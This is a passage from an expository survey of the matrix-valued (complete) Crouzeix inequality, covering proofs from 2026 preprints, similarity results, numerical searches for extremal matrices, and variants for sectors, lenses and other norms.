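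Åhag, Czyż and Virtanen proved the complete inequality for 3×3 matrices in a preprint first posted in August 2026. Sam Looi of Caltech had finished another proof early that month and sent it to colleagues. The version he posted on 31 October, *A short proof of the complete Crouzeix inequality in dimension three*, takes about two pages and avoids the commutation problem by reducing the question to a single column of functions.

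For a column, the problem does not arise. Let f₁, …, f_N be scalar functions with |f₁|² + ⋯ + |f_N|² ≤ 1 on a convex region Ω around W(A). Looi proves that

‖f₁(A)x‖² + ⋯ + ‖f_N(A)x‖² ≤ 4 for every vector x of length 1.

Applying the scalar theorem to each function would give only 4N. Looi's proof is related to the perturbation lemma. It assigns to each such column g a real number q(g), built from the errors of its entries, which are functions of A and commute with every fⱼ(A). It uses products of columns instead of powers. The product f⊗g has the entries fⱼ·g_ℓ, and their squared absolute values again add up to at most 1. If the sum above could exceed 4 for some x, then q(f) would be negative and q(f⊗g) would be at most 2q(g) for every g. So q would at least double in absolute value with each further factor f and go to minus infinity. This is a contradiction, because the Cauchy integral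 gives a lower bound on q(g) that does not depend on the length of the column.

It remains to get from a full matrix F to a column. Suppose that the best constant c for m×m functions on Ω is greater than 2. By compactness, some F with ‖F‖ ≤ 1 on Ω attains it, so T = F(A) has norm c, and there are vectors ξ and η of length 1 with

Tξ = cη and T*η = cξ.

Looi now varies F. For a unitary m×m matrix U and a small real number t, the function

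F_t = (F + tU)(I + tU*F)⁻¹

also has norm at most 1 on Ω. This is the matrix version of moving the unit disk by a Möbius map, and Looi takes it from Hartz and McCarthy. The real part of η*F_t(A)ξ cannot exceed c, and it equals c at t = 0, so its derivative there is zero. To first order in t, F_t is F + t(U − FU*F), and the condition becomes

(1 − c²) · Re(η*(U⊗I)ξ) = 0,

where U⊗I is the block matrix with blocks uᵢⱼI. Since c > 1, the real part is zero. Replacing U by iU shows that the imaginary part is zero too.

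Now cut ξ into m pieces x₁, …, x_m, each a vector with d entries for a d×d matrix A, and cut η into y₁, …, y_m in the same way. Every m×m matrix is a combination of unitary ones, so the equation holds for all matrices in place of U, and therefore

yᵢ*xⱼ = 0 for all i and j.

The pieces xⱼ of ξ and the pieces yᵢ of η span perpendicular subspaces of d-dimensional space. When d ≤ 3, these subspaces cannot both have dimension 2 or more, so one of them is a line. If the xⱼ span a line, then each xⱼ equals αⱼx for a single unit vector x. So Tξ consists of the pieces fᵢ(A)x, where the fᵢ are the entries of the column Fα. The column estimate gives c² = ‖Tξ‖² ≤ 4, which contradicts c > 2. If the yᵢ span a line, the same argument applies to the transposes of A and F, because transposing A does not change W(A).

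In dimension four, both subspaces can be planes. Then ξ need not come from a single vector x, and the estimate has no column to apply to. This is the only step in the proof that depends on the dimension.

### A direct proof in all dimensions

OpenAI settled the general case with two preprints, *The complete Crouzeix theorem* of 23 September 2026 and *A direct proof of the complete Crouzeix inequality* of 26 September. Both are in the large collection of AI-written mathematics that the company put online on 6 October. Xie's survey of that collection, *What the Machine Invented* (2026), lists a Lean development that covers matrix-valued functions of every size and bounded operators on any Hilbert space.

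The direct proof needs no powers of F. Instead it uses Faber polynomials, which already gave the older GMRES bound with constant 2. Call them bₙ here, with b₀ = 1. Let Ω be a convex region around W(A) with a smooth, real-analytic boundary, and let ψ be the conformal map from the outside of the unit disk to the outside of Ω. As t runs around the unit circle, ψ(t) runs around the boundary of Ω, and the double-layer kernel at ψ(t), up to a positive factor, is

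N(t) = 2I + Σ (t̄ⁿbₙ(A) + tⁿbₙ(A)*), summed over n = 1, 2, 3, …

So N(t) is positive for every t.

It is easiest to follow the proof for a scalar function f with |f| ≤ 1 on Ω. Let c = ‖f(A)‖ > 0, and choose vectors x and y of length 1 with f(A)x = cy and f(A)*y = cx. The proof compares three sequences of numbers:

αₙ = x*bₙ(A)x, βₙ = y*bₙ(A)y, μₙ = y*bₙ(A)x.

Let a² be the sum of all |μₙ|², including n = 0. Since N(t) is positive, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

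|y*N(t)x|² ≤ (x*N(t)x)(y*N(t)y) ≤ ½(x*N(t)x)² + ½(y*N(t)y)².

Averaging over the circle turns each square into a sum of squared coefficients. The left side has average at least a², and (x*N(t)x)² has average 4 + 2Σ|αₙ|², summed from n = 1. With

s = 1 + ½Σ|αₙ|² and s′ = 1 + ½Σ|βₙ|²,

the result is a² ≤ 2s + 2s′.

An estimate in the other direction comes from multiplying by f. For any polynomial g, the choice of x and y gives

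c · x*g(A)x = y*(fg)(A)x.

Write g = ΣCₙbₙ and fg = ΣDₙbₙ. The right side is ΣDₙμₙ, which is at most a times the square root of Σ|Dₙ|². To bound the Dₙ, look at the boundary, where bₙ(ψ(t)) is tⁿ plus negative powers of t. The average of |g|² over the circle is therefore at least Σ|Cₙ|². The negative powers can add to it, but on a convex region they add no more than the terms with n ≥ 1 already contribute, because the kernel is also positive for scalar points of the boundary. So the average of |g|² lies between

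Σ|Cₙ|² and |C₀|² + 2(|C₁|² + |C₂|² + ⋯).

Multiplying by f cannot raise the average, and hence Σ|Dₙ|² ≤ |C₀|² + 2(|C₁|² + |C₂|² + ⋯).

Now take C₀ = 1 and let Cₙ be half the conjugate of αₙ for n ≥ 1. Then x*g(A)x and the last bound are both equal to s, so cs ≤ a√s, or s ≤ a²/c². In the same way, c · y*g(A)y = y*(gf)(A)x gives s′ ≤ a²/c². (The series may be infinite, but one can cut it off and take a limit.) Altogether

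a² ≤ 2s + 2s′ ≤ 4a²/c².

Since y*f(A)x = c is not zero, a is not zero either, and it follows that c ≤ 2.

For the extremal matrix (0 2; 0 0) and f(z) = z on the unit disk, we have bₙ(z) = zⁿ, x = (0, 1) and y = (1, 0). All αₙ and βₙ with n ≥ 1 are zero, and the only nonzero μₙ is μ₁ = 2. Therefore a² = 4, s = s′ = 1, and every inequality in the chain is an equality.

For a matrix-valued F, the vectors x and y again split into m pieces, and each αₙ becomes an m×m matrix with entries xᵢ*bₙ(A)xⱼ. Sums of squared entries replace the squared absolute values, and Xie describes a trace inequality for positive 2×2 block matrices that replaces Cauchy–Schwarz. The estimate for x uses FG and the one for y uses GF, but the proof does not require FG = GF. With m = 1, the argument also gives a new proof of the scalar theorem.

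The step from matrices to bounded operators is the same as for the scalar theorem.

### The same method for the annulus

In November, Putinar and Tsikalas separated this proof from the convex region. They allow any suitable Hilbert space of holomorphic functions in place of the Faber series. Let eₙ be an orthonormal basis of such a space. The main condition on T is that

Re tr(X*Ψ(X)) ≥ 0 for every X, where Ψ(X) = Σ eₙ(T)Xeₙ(T)*

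and X runs over all matrices (in infinite dimensions, over all Hilbert–Schmidt operators). If M is the largest factor by which a function F with ‖F‖ ≤ 1 can increase the norm in the space, then ‖F(T)‖ ≤ √2·M. For a convex region, M is at most √2, which gives 2 again.

For the annulus 1/R < |z| < R, the proof uses Laurent series Σcₙzⁿ with squared norm ΣR^(2|n|)|cₙ|². The sum of the mean squares of such a function on the two boundary circles is Σ(R^(2n) + R^(−2n))|cₙ|², which is between 1 and 2 times the squared norm. Multiplication by F cannot increase the boundary sum, so M ≤ √2 here as well. The annulus is therefore a complete 2-spectral set for every operator with ‖T‖ ≤ R and ‖T⁻¹‖ ≤ R. Jin and Lorist and Schwenninger had proved this only for scalar functions, and all earlier complete bounds were larger than 2.

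### One change of basis for all functions

The complete inequality has a consequence that the scalar one does not. By a theorem that Vern Paulsen proved in 1984, a set X is a complete K-spectral set for A exactly when

A = SBS⁻¹ with ‖S‖·‖S⁻¹‖ ≤ K,

for some operator B that has X as a complete spectral set, that is, with constant 1. One direction is easy. If A has this form, then every block of F(A) is Sfᵢⱼ(B)S⁻¹, so ‖F(A)‖ ≤ ‖S‖·‖S⁻¹‖·‖F(B)‖. The other direction is the theorem, and it needs the inequality for F of every size.

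So for every A there are S and B with ‖S‖·‖S⁻¹‖ ≤ 2 and

‖F(B)‖ ≤ max ‖F(z)‖ over z in W(A)

for all F. Suppose one measures vectors by ‖S⁻¹v‖ instead of ‖v‖. After scaling, the new length of a vector is between one and two times the old one, and in the new length f(A) never has norm above the maximum of |f| on W(A). The scalar theorem allows each function to have its own worst vector, with no connection between them. Paulsen's theorem explains all these factors of up to 2 by a single change of basis. For the disk, Okubo and Ando had already proved this in 1975.

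William Arveson proved that if X is a complete spectral set for B, then B has a normal dilation, which means that B is a corner of a normal operator N on a larger space. The spectrum of N lies on the boundary of X, and f(B) is the same corner of f(N) for every rational function f without poles in X. The dilation proof of von Neumann's inequality uses the case where X is the disk and N is unitary. Therefore every operator A is similar, through a change of basis with condition number at most 2, to a corner of a normal operator whose spectrum lies on the boundary of W(A).

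For A = (0 2; 0 0), all of this can be written down. W(A) is the unit disk, and

A = SBS⁻¹ with S = (2 0; 0 1) and B = (0 1; 0 0).

Here ‖S‖ = 2 and ‖S⁻¹‖ = 1, so ‖S‖·‖S⁻¹‖ = 2. The disk is a complete spectral set for every matrix of norm at most 1, and therefore for B, which has norm 1. The product cannot be smaller, because if the disk is a spectral set for B, then ‖B‖ ≤ 1, and so 2 = ‖A‖ ≤ ‖S‖·‖S⁻¹‖·‖B‖ ≤ ‖S‖·‖S⁻¹‖.

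The normal operator for this B is the shift U that moves every entry of a doubly infinite sequence up one place. It is unitary, and its spectrum is the unit circle. The corner of U for two neighbouring places is B = (0 1; 0 0). Higher powers of U move entries by two or more places, so their corners are zero, as are the higher powers of B. So p(B) is the corner of p(U) for every polynomial p.

B is better behaved than A only with respect to W(A), and it may be far from normal. If A is the matrix (1 ρ−1/ρ; 0 −1) with ρ = 1000, then ‖A‖ = 1000, so ‖B‖ is at least 500. Since B also has eigenvalues 1 and −1, its eigenvector matrix has a condition number of at least 500. When W(A) is much too large to give a useful bound for A, it is also too large for B.

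### Computing the change of basis

OpenAI's preprint of 23 September first proves the similarity, then derives the inequality from it. Let Ω again be a slightly larger convex region with a real-analytic boundary, let f be a conformal map from Ω onto the unit disk, and put T = f(A). In Putinar and Tsikalas's statement of the main result, there is an invertible matrix R with ‖R‖·‖R⁻¹‖ ≤ 2 such that RTR⁻¹ has norm at most 1. The matrix-valued form of von Neumann's inequality then applies to RTR⁻¹, and undoing the change of basis multiplies the bound by at most 2.

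For a particular matrix, one can compute the best R. The condition ‖RTR⁻¹‖ ≤ 1 depends only on the positive definite matrix H = R*R, and it is the same as

T*HT ≤ H.

If one also requires I ≤ H ≤ kI, then the condition number of R is at most √k. Finding the smallest k is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem that standard solvers can handle. By Paulsen's theorem, the square root of this smallest k is the best complete constant for A on Ω, so once the conformal map is known, one can compute the constant without searching over functions. The 2026 theorem guarantees that the smallest k is at most 4. For T = (0 2; 0 0) and a diagonal H with entries h₁ and h₂, the condition is 4h₁ ≤ h₂. The best choice is H = (1 0; 0 4) with k = 4, which gives the matrix S of the example up to scaling.

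Xie points out that the preprint treats each enclosing region Ω separately and does not take the limit to W(A). This omission matters little for the existence of S and B, because the complete inequality holds on W(A) and Paulsen's theorem applies there directly.

### The numerical radius of p(A)

The similarity also improves what one can say about the numerical range of p(A). If |p| ≤ 1 on W(A), the scalar theorem gives w(p(A)) ≤ ‖p(A)‖ ≤ 2. Davidson, Paulsen and Woerdeman (2018), in *Complete spectral sets and numerical range*, proved a better estimate. If X is a complete K-spectral set for A, then

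w(p(A)) ≤ ½(K + 1/K) · max |p| on X,

and the same holds for matrix-valued polynomials.

With K = 2, a few lines are enough to prove it. Write p(A) = SDS⁻¹, where D = p(B) has norm at most 1. One can choose S to be positive definite, by moving its unitary factor into B, and scale it so that the eigenvalues of S² lie between ½ and 2. For a vector x of length 1,

|x*p(A)x| = |(Sx)*D(S⁻¹x)| ≤ ‖Sx‖·‖S⁻¹x‖ ≤ ½(‖Sx‖² + ‖S⁻¹x‖²).

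The last expression is ½x*(S² + S⁻²)x. Since r + 1/r is at most 2 + ½ when r is between ½ and 2, the expression is at most ½(2 + ½) = 5/4.

| Complete constant K | Bound on w(p(A)) when \|p\| ≤ 1 on W(A) |
|---|---|
| 11.08 | 5.59 |
| 1 + √2 | √2 ≈ 1.414 |
| 2 | 1.25 |

The new bound is about 12 per cent lower than the 2017 bound. Davidson and colleagues had already proved the bound 5/4 for operators whose numerical range is a disk. The same 2×2 matrix shows that the general bound cannot be smaller. Take A = (0 2; 0 0) and f(z) = (z + ½)/(1 + z/2), which maps the unit disk onto itself. Then f(0) = ½ and f′(0) = ¾, so f(A) = (½ 3/2; 0 ½). The numerical range of f(A) is the disk of radius ¾ around ½, which contains the point 5/4. When f is a power of z, Berger's inequality gives the constant 1.

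### Functions of two matrices

Matrix-valued functions also appear when a formula contains two matrices. Let q(z, w) = Σcⱼₖzʲwᵏ be a polynomial in two variables, and consider the linear map that sends a matrix X to

Σ cⱼₖ AʲXBᵏ,

where B is now any second matrix. Measure X by its Frobenius norm ‖X‖_F, the square root of the sum of the squared absolute values of its entries. Stacking the columns of X into one vector turns the map into F(A) for the matrix-valued polynomial F(z) = q(z, Bᵀ), where Bᵀ is the transpose of B. The complete inequality, applied to A, bounds the norm of the map by 2 · max ‖q(z, Bᵀ)‖ over z in W(A). The scalar theorem, applied to Bᵀ, bounds each ‖q(z, Bᵀ)‖ by 2 · max |q(z, w)| over w in W(B), because B and Bᵀ have the same numerical range. Together they give the factor 4.

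An important case is q(z, w) = (f(z) − f(w))/(z − w) for a polynomial f. The map then sends A − B to f(A) − f(B). Since q(z, w) is the average of f′ over the segment from w to z,

‖f(A) − f(B)‖_F ≤ 4 · max |f′| · ‖A − B‖_F,

with the maximum over the convex hull of W(A) and W(B). This limits how much an error in A can change f(A). In 2025 Crouzeix and Kressner published a two-variable extension of the 2017 theorem, with derivatives of matrix functions as the application. With the constants of that time, the factor is (1 + √2)², or about 5.83. The scalar theorem of July 2026 lowers only one of the two factors 1 + √2 and gives about 4.83, and the complete theorem lowers the other. When A and B are normal, both factors are 1.

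The exponential once more has a better bound of its own. If W(A) and W(B) lie in the left half-plane, then

e^A − e^B = ∫ e^(rA)(A − B)e^((1−r)B) dr, with r from 0 to 1,

and both exponentials under the integral have norm at most 1, so the constant is 1 instead of 4.

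## When the constant 2 is reached and when a smaller one holds

The constant 2 holds for every matrix, but the smallest constant for a single matrix A is ψ(A), the supremum of ‖p(A)‖ over all polynomials p with |p| ≤ 1 on W(A). It is 1 for a normal matrix and 2 for (0 2; 0 0). It stays the same when one adds a multiple of the identity to A, multiplies A by a nonzero number or changes the orthonormal basis. If ψ(A) is well below 2, the theorem's bound overestimates ‖p(A)‖ for every p.

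### Searching for the worst matrices

Long before the proof, Greenbaum and Overton (2018), in *Numerical investigation of Crouzeix's conjecture*, used a computer to look for counterexamples. They minimised the ratio

(max |p| on W(A)) / ‖p(A)‖.

This ratio is the reciprocal of the one that ψ(A) maximises, so a value below 0.5 would have refuted the conjecture. The search used BFGS, a descent method, to vary the entries of a real n×n matrix and the coefficients of a real polynomial of degree at most n − 1 together. It used 100 random starting points for each n from 3 to 8.

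No run went below 0.5. For each n, the best run came within a millionth of 0.5 and gave a matrix whose numerical range was almost a disk, with width and height differing by less than 1 per cent. For n = 3, 4 and 5, this matrix was nearly a shifted and scaled copy of one with (0 2; 0 0) as a separate block, and the polynomial was nearly linear, with its root at the centre of the disk. Many other runs got stuck at 1, including 70 of the 100 for n = 8. In those runs, W(A) was shaped like an ice cream cone, and |p| was largest at the tip, which was an eigenvalue with its own 1×1 block.

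Overton (2021), in *Local Minimizers of the Crouzeix Ratio*, drew his starting points from a distribution with heavy tails because M. Hairer had pointed out that normally distributed ones might favour disks. In nearly half a million runs, with matrices up to size 10, the smallest ratio he found was still 0.5. He also found many local minima between 0.5 and 1, such as 0.84375 for 2×2 matrices and cubic polynomials.

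The known matrices that reach 0.5 exactly are built from Crabb matrices. The k×k Crabb matrix has the entries √2, 1, …, 1, √2 just above the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and for k = 2 it is (0 2; 0 0). Its numerical range is the unit disk, and the only nonzero entry of its (k − 1)th power is a 2. The 7×7 matrix in the Taylor example was a Crabb matrix. Overton conjectured that a polynomial reaches 0.5 only if it is a multiple of (z − λ)ᵏ⁻¹ and A, up to shift, scale and basis, has a k×k Crabb matrix as a block, with the numerical range of the rest of A inside the same disk. There are many more examples with other holomorphic functions in place of polynomials, and for the 3×3 case he cites Crouzeix's *Some constants related to numerical ranges* (2016).

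Other polynomials can still come arbitrarily close to 0.5. Greenbaum and Overton proved this for every non-constant polynomial. If p has a simple root λ, take

A = λI + ε(0 2; 0 0).

If λ is a simple root of p, the numerical range of A = λI + ε·(0 2; 0 0) is the disk of radius ε around λ. For small ε, |p| is at most about ε|p′(λ)| on this disk, while p(A) = εp′(λ)·(0 2; 0 0) has norm 2ε|p′(λ)|, so the ratio tends to 2 as ε shrinks. For a multiple root, a larger Crabb matrix gives the same limit. The calculation works for any non-constant holomorphic function with a zero, so for no such function does the bound hold for all matrices with a constant below 2. The exponential and the resolvent, which do have the constant 1, have no zeros.

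### Jordan blocks

The numerical range of A can be a disk even when ψ(A) is not 2. Let Jₙ be the n×n Jordan block with ones just above the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying Jₙ by e^(iθ) has the same effect as a change of orthonormal basis, so W(Jₙ) is a disk around 0. Its radius is the largest eigenvalue of ½(Jₙ + Jₙ*), which is r = cos(π/(n + 1)). Jₙⁿ⁻¹ has norm 1, because its only nonzero entry is a 1 in the corner, while |zⁿ⁻¹| is at most rⁿ⁻¹ on the disk. So ψ(Jₙ) is at least 1/rⁿ⁻¹.

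For n = 3, r is cos 45° and r² = ½, so the polynomial z² gives a ratio of 2. (J₃ is the 3×3 Crabb matrix divided by √2.) For n = 4, r is cos 36°, or about 0.809, and z³ gives a ratio of only 1.89.

No other polynomial does better. Let D be the diagonal matrix with entries 1, r, r², …, rⁿ⁻¹. Then

Jₙ/r = D Jₙ D⁻¹,

and the numerical range of Jₙ/r is the unit disk. Since ‖Jₙ‖ = 1, von Neumann's inequality bounds ‖p(Jₙ)‖ by the maximum of |p| on that disk. Going from p(Jₙ) to p(Jₙ/r) = D p(Jₙ) D⁻¹ multiplies the norm by at most ‖D‖·‖D⁻¹‖ = 1/rⁿ⁻¹. This equals the lower bound, so

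ψ(Jₙ) = 1/cosⁿ⁻¹(π/(n + 1)).

ψ(Jₙ) is 1.78 for n = 5, 1.45 for n = 10 and 1.05 for n = 100. The 4×4 Crabb matrix has superdiagonal entries √2, 1, √2, whereas those of a multiple of J₄ are all equal. This difference raises ψ from 1.89 to 2.

### Only disks give 2

Jin (2026), in *Rigidity at the Extremal Crouzeix Constant*, a preprint of 1 September, proved that if ψ(A) = 2, then W(A) is a disk of positive radius. This explains the disks found in the numerical searches. He does not claim the converse, and J₄ is a counterexample to it. He used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to develop the proof and a Lean version.

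The proof first deals with eigenvalues on the boundary of W(A). Each such eigenvalue has a 1×1 block, where |p| ≤ 1, so the norm 2 must come from the rest of A. Induction on the size of the matrix settles this case. If all eigenvalues lie in the interior of W(A), there is an extremal function f with ‖f(A)‖ = 2 and |f| = 1 on the whole boundary.

Put T = f(A), and take x, u and m₁ from the perturbation lemma. For c = 2, the lemma's two inequalities become

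2m₁ ≥ −‖u‖² and ‖u‖² ≤ −2m₁.

Both must be equalities, and so must every inequality in the telescoping sum, so V*Q*ⁿu equals 2T*ⁿx and has the same length as u for every n. But the eigenvalues of T lie inside the unit disk, so T*ⁿx tends to zero. Hence u = 0 and T*x = 0. Let y = ½Tx. Then Tx = 2y and T*y = 2x, and the same argument for A* gives Ty = 0. Therefore f(A) has the matrix (0 2; 0 0) as a separate block on the plane spanned by y and x. Jin notes that Åhag, Czyż, Perälä and Virtanen had already found such a block, along with stability results and strong restrictions on the 3×3 case.

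The condition u = 0 also says something about the double-layer kernel P. At almost every boundary point σ,

P(σ)(y − f(σ)x) = 0.

For A = (0 2; 0 0) and f(z) = z, the kernel is (1/π)(1 σ̄; σ 1) and the vector y − f(σ)x is (1, −σ), so their product is zero.

This identity makes f a rational function. Let r = (σI − A)⁻¹(y − f(σ)x). Since P(σ) sends y − f(σ)x to zero, r*Ar/r*r is a point where W(A) touches its tangent line at σ. A corner of W(A) would be an eigenvalue, and all the eigenvalues lie inside, so W(A) is not a polygon and its boundary has a curved arc. On that arc the tangent line touches W(A) only at σ, and hence r*Ar = σ·r*r. Expanding this equation with the relations between x, y and T gives

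f(σ) = 2·x*(σI − A)⁻¹x / y*(σI − A)⁻¹x.

The formula then holds throughout W(A), because two holomorphic functions that agree on a boundary arc agree everywhere. In the 2×2 example, the numerator is 2/σ and the denominator is 2/σ², which gives f(σ) = σ.

The last step uses algebraic geometry. The zeros of the rational function f lie inside W(A), its poles lie outside, and it tends to infinity far away. Jin deduces that |f| = 1 only on the boundary of W(A), which is therefore the complete set of real points of an algebraic curve. Write A = H + iK with H and K Hermitian. Every line s + uX + vY = 0 that touches W(A) satisfies

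det(sI + uH + vK) = 0.

For real u and v, all solutions s are real, because they are the negatives of the eigenvalues of uH + vK. The polynomial that describes the curve's tangent lines is a factor of this determinant, so its solutions are real too, and for almost every direction each one gives a different tangent line of the boundary. A strictly convex closed curve has exactly two tangent lines in each direction, so the polynomial has degree 2 and the boundary is an ellipse. The equation |f|² = 1 can be written as a polynomial equation in X and Y whose terms of highest degree are a multiple of a power of X² + Y². The polynomial that defines the ellipse is a factor of this one, so its quadratic part is a multiple of X² + Y², and the ellipse is a circle.

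The theorem confirms part of Overton's conjecture. If a polynomial p reaches the ratio 0.5, it is the extremal function for p(A). Such a function is unique and has constant absolute value on the boundary. On a circle with centre λ, the only polynomials with constant absolute value are multiples of powers of z − λ.

### The exact value for 2×2 matrices

For any matrix whose numerical range is not a disk, ψ(A) is now strictly below 2. Crouzeix's 2004 formula for 2×2 matrices shows how far below. A 2×2 matrix with two different eigenvalues can be shifted, scaled and rotated into

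A = (1 ρ−1/ρ; 0 −1),

the family from the comparison of bounds, where ρ is the eigenvector condition number. W(A) is an ellipse with foci ±1. The extremal function φ is a conformal map of this ellipse onto the unit disk, and Mashreghi, Moucha and colleagues (2025), in *A Schwarz-Jack lemma, circularly symmetric domains and numerical ranges*, show that it is odd. So φ takes opposite values at the two eigenvalues, φ(A) = φ(1)·A, and since ‖A‖ = ρ,

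ψ(A) = ρ·|φ(1)|.

Szegő found the conformal map in terms of elliptic functions. Li (2020), in *On the Uniqueness of Functions that Maximize the Crouzeix Ratio*, uses it to give an equivalent form of Crouzeix's formula. Written as a product over n = 1, 2, 3, …, the result is

ψ(A) = 2 · ∏ [(1 + ρ⁻⁸ⁿ)/(1 + ρ⁴⁻⁸ⁿ)]².

| ρ | Short axis ÷ long axis of W(A) | ψ(A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.18 | 1.200 |
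| 1.5 | 0.38 | 1.486 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.785 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 1.952 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 1.9996 |

For thin ellipses, ψ(A) is almost equal to ρ, so the eigenvector bound is nearly the best possible. For nearly round ones, 2 − ψ(A) is roughly (1 − axis ratio)². If the minor axis is 2 per cent shorter than the major axis, the constant is therefore only about 0.0004 below 2.

A larger matrix with the same numerical range can have a larger ψ. For ρ = 1.2 the ellipse has semi-axes 1.017 and 0.183. Adding (0 0.366; 0 0) to A as a second diagonal block leaves W unchanged, because the block's numerical range is a disk of radius 0.183, which fits inside the ellipse. But φ maps the new block to a matrix of norm 1.58, so ψ rises from 1.20 to at least 1.58.

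### One constant for each matrix size

Let C_N be the supremum of ψ(A) over all N×N matrices. Malman, Mashreghi and colleagues (2024) showed in *On the Crouzeix ratio for N × N matrices* that each C_N is below 1 + √2, but they knew no explicit smaller bound, even for C₃.

The best constant C_N for N × N matrices is now known for every N, with C₁ = 1 and C_N = 2 for N ≥ 2. The theorem gives the upper bound of 2, and the matrix (0 2; 0 0), padded with zeros when N > 2, reaches it. The theorem also replaces the bound 1 + √(1 + a) for a fixed shape, where a lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the shape, because that bound is never below 2.

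The 2024 proof also required a study of how ψ(A) changes with A, and those results are still useful. Malman and colleagues showed that ψ is continuous at A if all eigenvalues lie in the interior of W(A), but that it can jump elsewhere. Take the 3×3 matrix with the two blocks 1 and (0 t; 0 0). For t = 0 it is Hermitian, so ψ = 1. For t > 0 its numerical range lies in the strip |Im z| ≤ t/2, on which the function

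f(z) = tanh(πz/(2t))

has absolute value at most 1. Since f′(0) = π/(2t), f turns the second block into (0 π/2; 0 0). So ψ is at least π/2, or about 1.57, however small t is.

A rounding error in one entry can therefore raise ψ from 1 to more than 1.57. This matters less for computations than it might seem, because f gets steeper as t shrinks. When the holomorphic function is held fixed instead, a tiny t changes f(A) only slightly.

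### Sectors and lenses

In applications, one often doesn't know W(A) but does know a simple region that contains it. One can then use the maximum of |f| over that region and ask for the smallest constant that works for every A with W(A) in the region. Badea, Crouzeix and Delyon studied this question for general convex regions in *Convex domains and K-spectral sets*, and Beckermann and Crouzeix (2006) studied it for sectors and parabolas in *Inequalities related to the numerical range*. The smallest constant is 1 for a half-plane and 2 for a disk.

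For a sector with opening angle 2α, a 2×2 matrix gives a lower bound. Let

B = I + 2 sin α·(0 1; 0 0).

Its numerical range is the disk around 1 that touches both sides of the sector. With q = π/(2α), the function f(z) = (z^q − 1)/(z^q + 1) maps the sector onto the unit disk. Since f(1) = 0 and f′(1) = q/2, the norm of f(B) is q sin α, and the sector's constant is at least

π sin α/(2α).

| Opening angle 2α | Lower bound for the constant |
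|---|---|
| 180° | 1 |
| 120° | 1.299 |
| 90° | √2 ≈ 1.414 |
| 60° | 1.5 |
| 30° | 1.553 |
| tends to 0° | π/2 ≈ 1.571 |

The same constants apply to lenses, the intersections of two disks. Suppose that each disk is a spectral set for A with constant 1, and that the boundary circles meet at angle 2α inside the lens. A Möbius map that sends one corner of the lens to 0 and the other to infinity turns the lens into the sector. It also turns each disk condition into the condition that the numerical range lies in a half-plane.

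*Fixed Convex-Lens Spectral Constants* (preprint, August 2026) proves that the lower bound is exact for all operators λI + N with N² = 0, in any dimension. The numerical range of such an operator is an open or closed disk of radius ‖N‖/2 centered at λ. The disk must fit in the sector, which limits ‖N‖, and the Schwarz–Pick lemma limits |f′(λ)|. Together, these limits give π sin α/(2α).

Other operators might need a larger constant. In August the exact value was known only for the half-plane. For the right angle, *Fixed Convex-Lens Spectral Constants* gives the bound √2 for several families of functions. Putinar and Tsikalas's later bound of √2 for right-angled sectors, cited earlier, applies without that restriction. It equals the lower bound in the table, so √2 is the exact constant for the right angle. For other angles below 180°, there is still a gap between the table's lower bounds and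 the general upper bound of 2.

A sector's smaller constant multiplies the maximum of |f| over a larger region, so it does not always give the better bound. For example, the numerical range W(B) for α = 45° is a disk that touches the sector's sides. The maximum of |f| for f(z) = (z² − 1)/(z² + 1) is therefore 1 on both the sector and W(B). The sector gives a bound of √2, which is the exact norm of f(B), while W(B) gives a bound of 2. For f(z) = z − 1, the norm of f(B) is also √2, and W(B) gives exactly that bound, while the sector gives no bound because f is unbounded there.

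## Other norms and other definitions of the numerical range

Crouzeix's inequality uses the Euclidean length of vectors and the maximum of |p| over W(A). With another measure of length, the constant 2 fails, and no single constant works for matrices of every size. If we keep the Euclidean length but replace W(A) with a somewhat larger set, the constant drops below 2 and can reach 1.

### The numerical range in another norm

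A common alternative to the spectral norm is the 1-norm ‖A‖₁, the largest sum of absolute values in any column of A. It is the largest factor by which A can multiply |x₁| + ⋯ + |xₙ|. The numbers x*Ax come from the Euclidean inner product and have no special relation to this norm, so the numerical range needs a definition that uses only the norm.

The general setting is a Banach algebra, a complete normed space whose elements one can also multiply, with ‖ST‖ ≤ ‖S‖·‖T‖ and a unit I of norm 1. The algebraic numerical range V(T) of an element T is the set of all numbers φ(T), where φ is a linear functional with norm 1 and φ(I) = 1. Equivalently, V(T) consists of the points z with

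|z − λ| ≤ ‖T − λI‖ for every complex number λ.

For operators on a Hilbert space, V(T) is the closure of W(T). In every Banach algebra, V(T) is convex and contains the spectrum of T, and ‖T‖ is at most e ≈ 2.718 times the largest absolute value of any point in V(T). For operators on a Hilbert space, the factor is 2 instead of e.

Blazhko, Homza and colleagues (2024), in *The algebraic numerical range as a spectral set in Banach algebras*, found that V(A) is easy to draw in the 1-norm, because it is the convex hull of one Gershgorin disk per column. Each disk is centred at the column's diagonal entry, and its radius is the sum of the absolute values of the column's other entries. For P = (1 1; 0 0), the columns give the point 1 and the unit disk, so V(P) is the unit disk.

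Another numerical range of T is the set of numbers φ(Tx), where the vector x and the linear functional φ have norm 1 and φ(x) = 1. Müller and Tomilov (2026), in *Numerical and essential numerical ranges on ℓ_p*, studied this set for the p-norms (Σ|xⱼ|ᵖ)^(1/p). When p ≠ 2, this set is not convex for some 2×2 matrices. The closure of its convex hull is V(T).

### A shift for which no constant works

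Let J be the n×n Jordan block. In the 1-norm V(J) is the unit disk, because every column except the first gives that disk. If p(z) = a₀ + a₁z + ⋯ + aₙ₋₁zⁿ⁻¹, the last column of p(J) contains all the coefficients, so

‖p(J)‖₁ = |a₀| + |a₁| + ⋯ + |aₙ₋₁|.

A counterexample therefore needs a polynomial with large coefficients that is still small on the disk. The Rudin–Shapiro polynomials have this property. Start with P = Q = 1, and repeatedly replace a pair P, Q with m coefficients each by P + zᵐQ and P − zᵐQ. The coefficients are always 1 or −1. On the unit circle,

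|P + zᵐQ|² + |P − zᵐQ|² = 2(|P|² + |Q|²),

so |P|² + |Q|² doubles whenever the number of coefficients doubles. With n coefficients it equals 2n, so |P| ≤ √(2n) on the disk, while ‖P(J)‖₁ = n. The ratio is at least √(n/2). For n = 16 this is 2.83, which is already larger than 1 + √2, and it grows without limit.

Similarly, Blazhko and colleagues prove that the constant for J is at least n^|1/p − 1/2|/√6 for every p-norm and every n. This bound grows with n unless p = 2. The shift on infinite sequences contains J of every size as a corner, so it has no finite constant when p ≠ 2. When p = 2, its constant is 1 by von Neumann's inequality.

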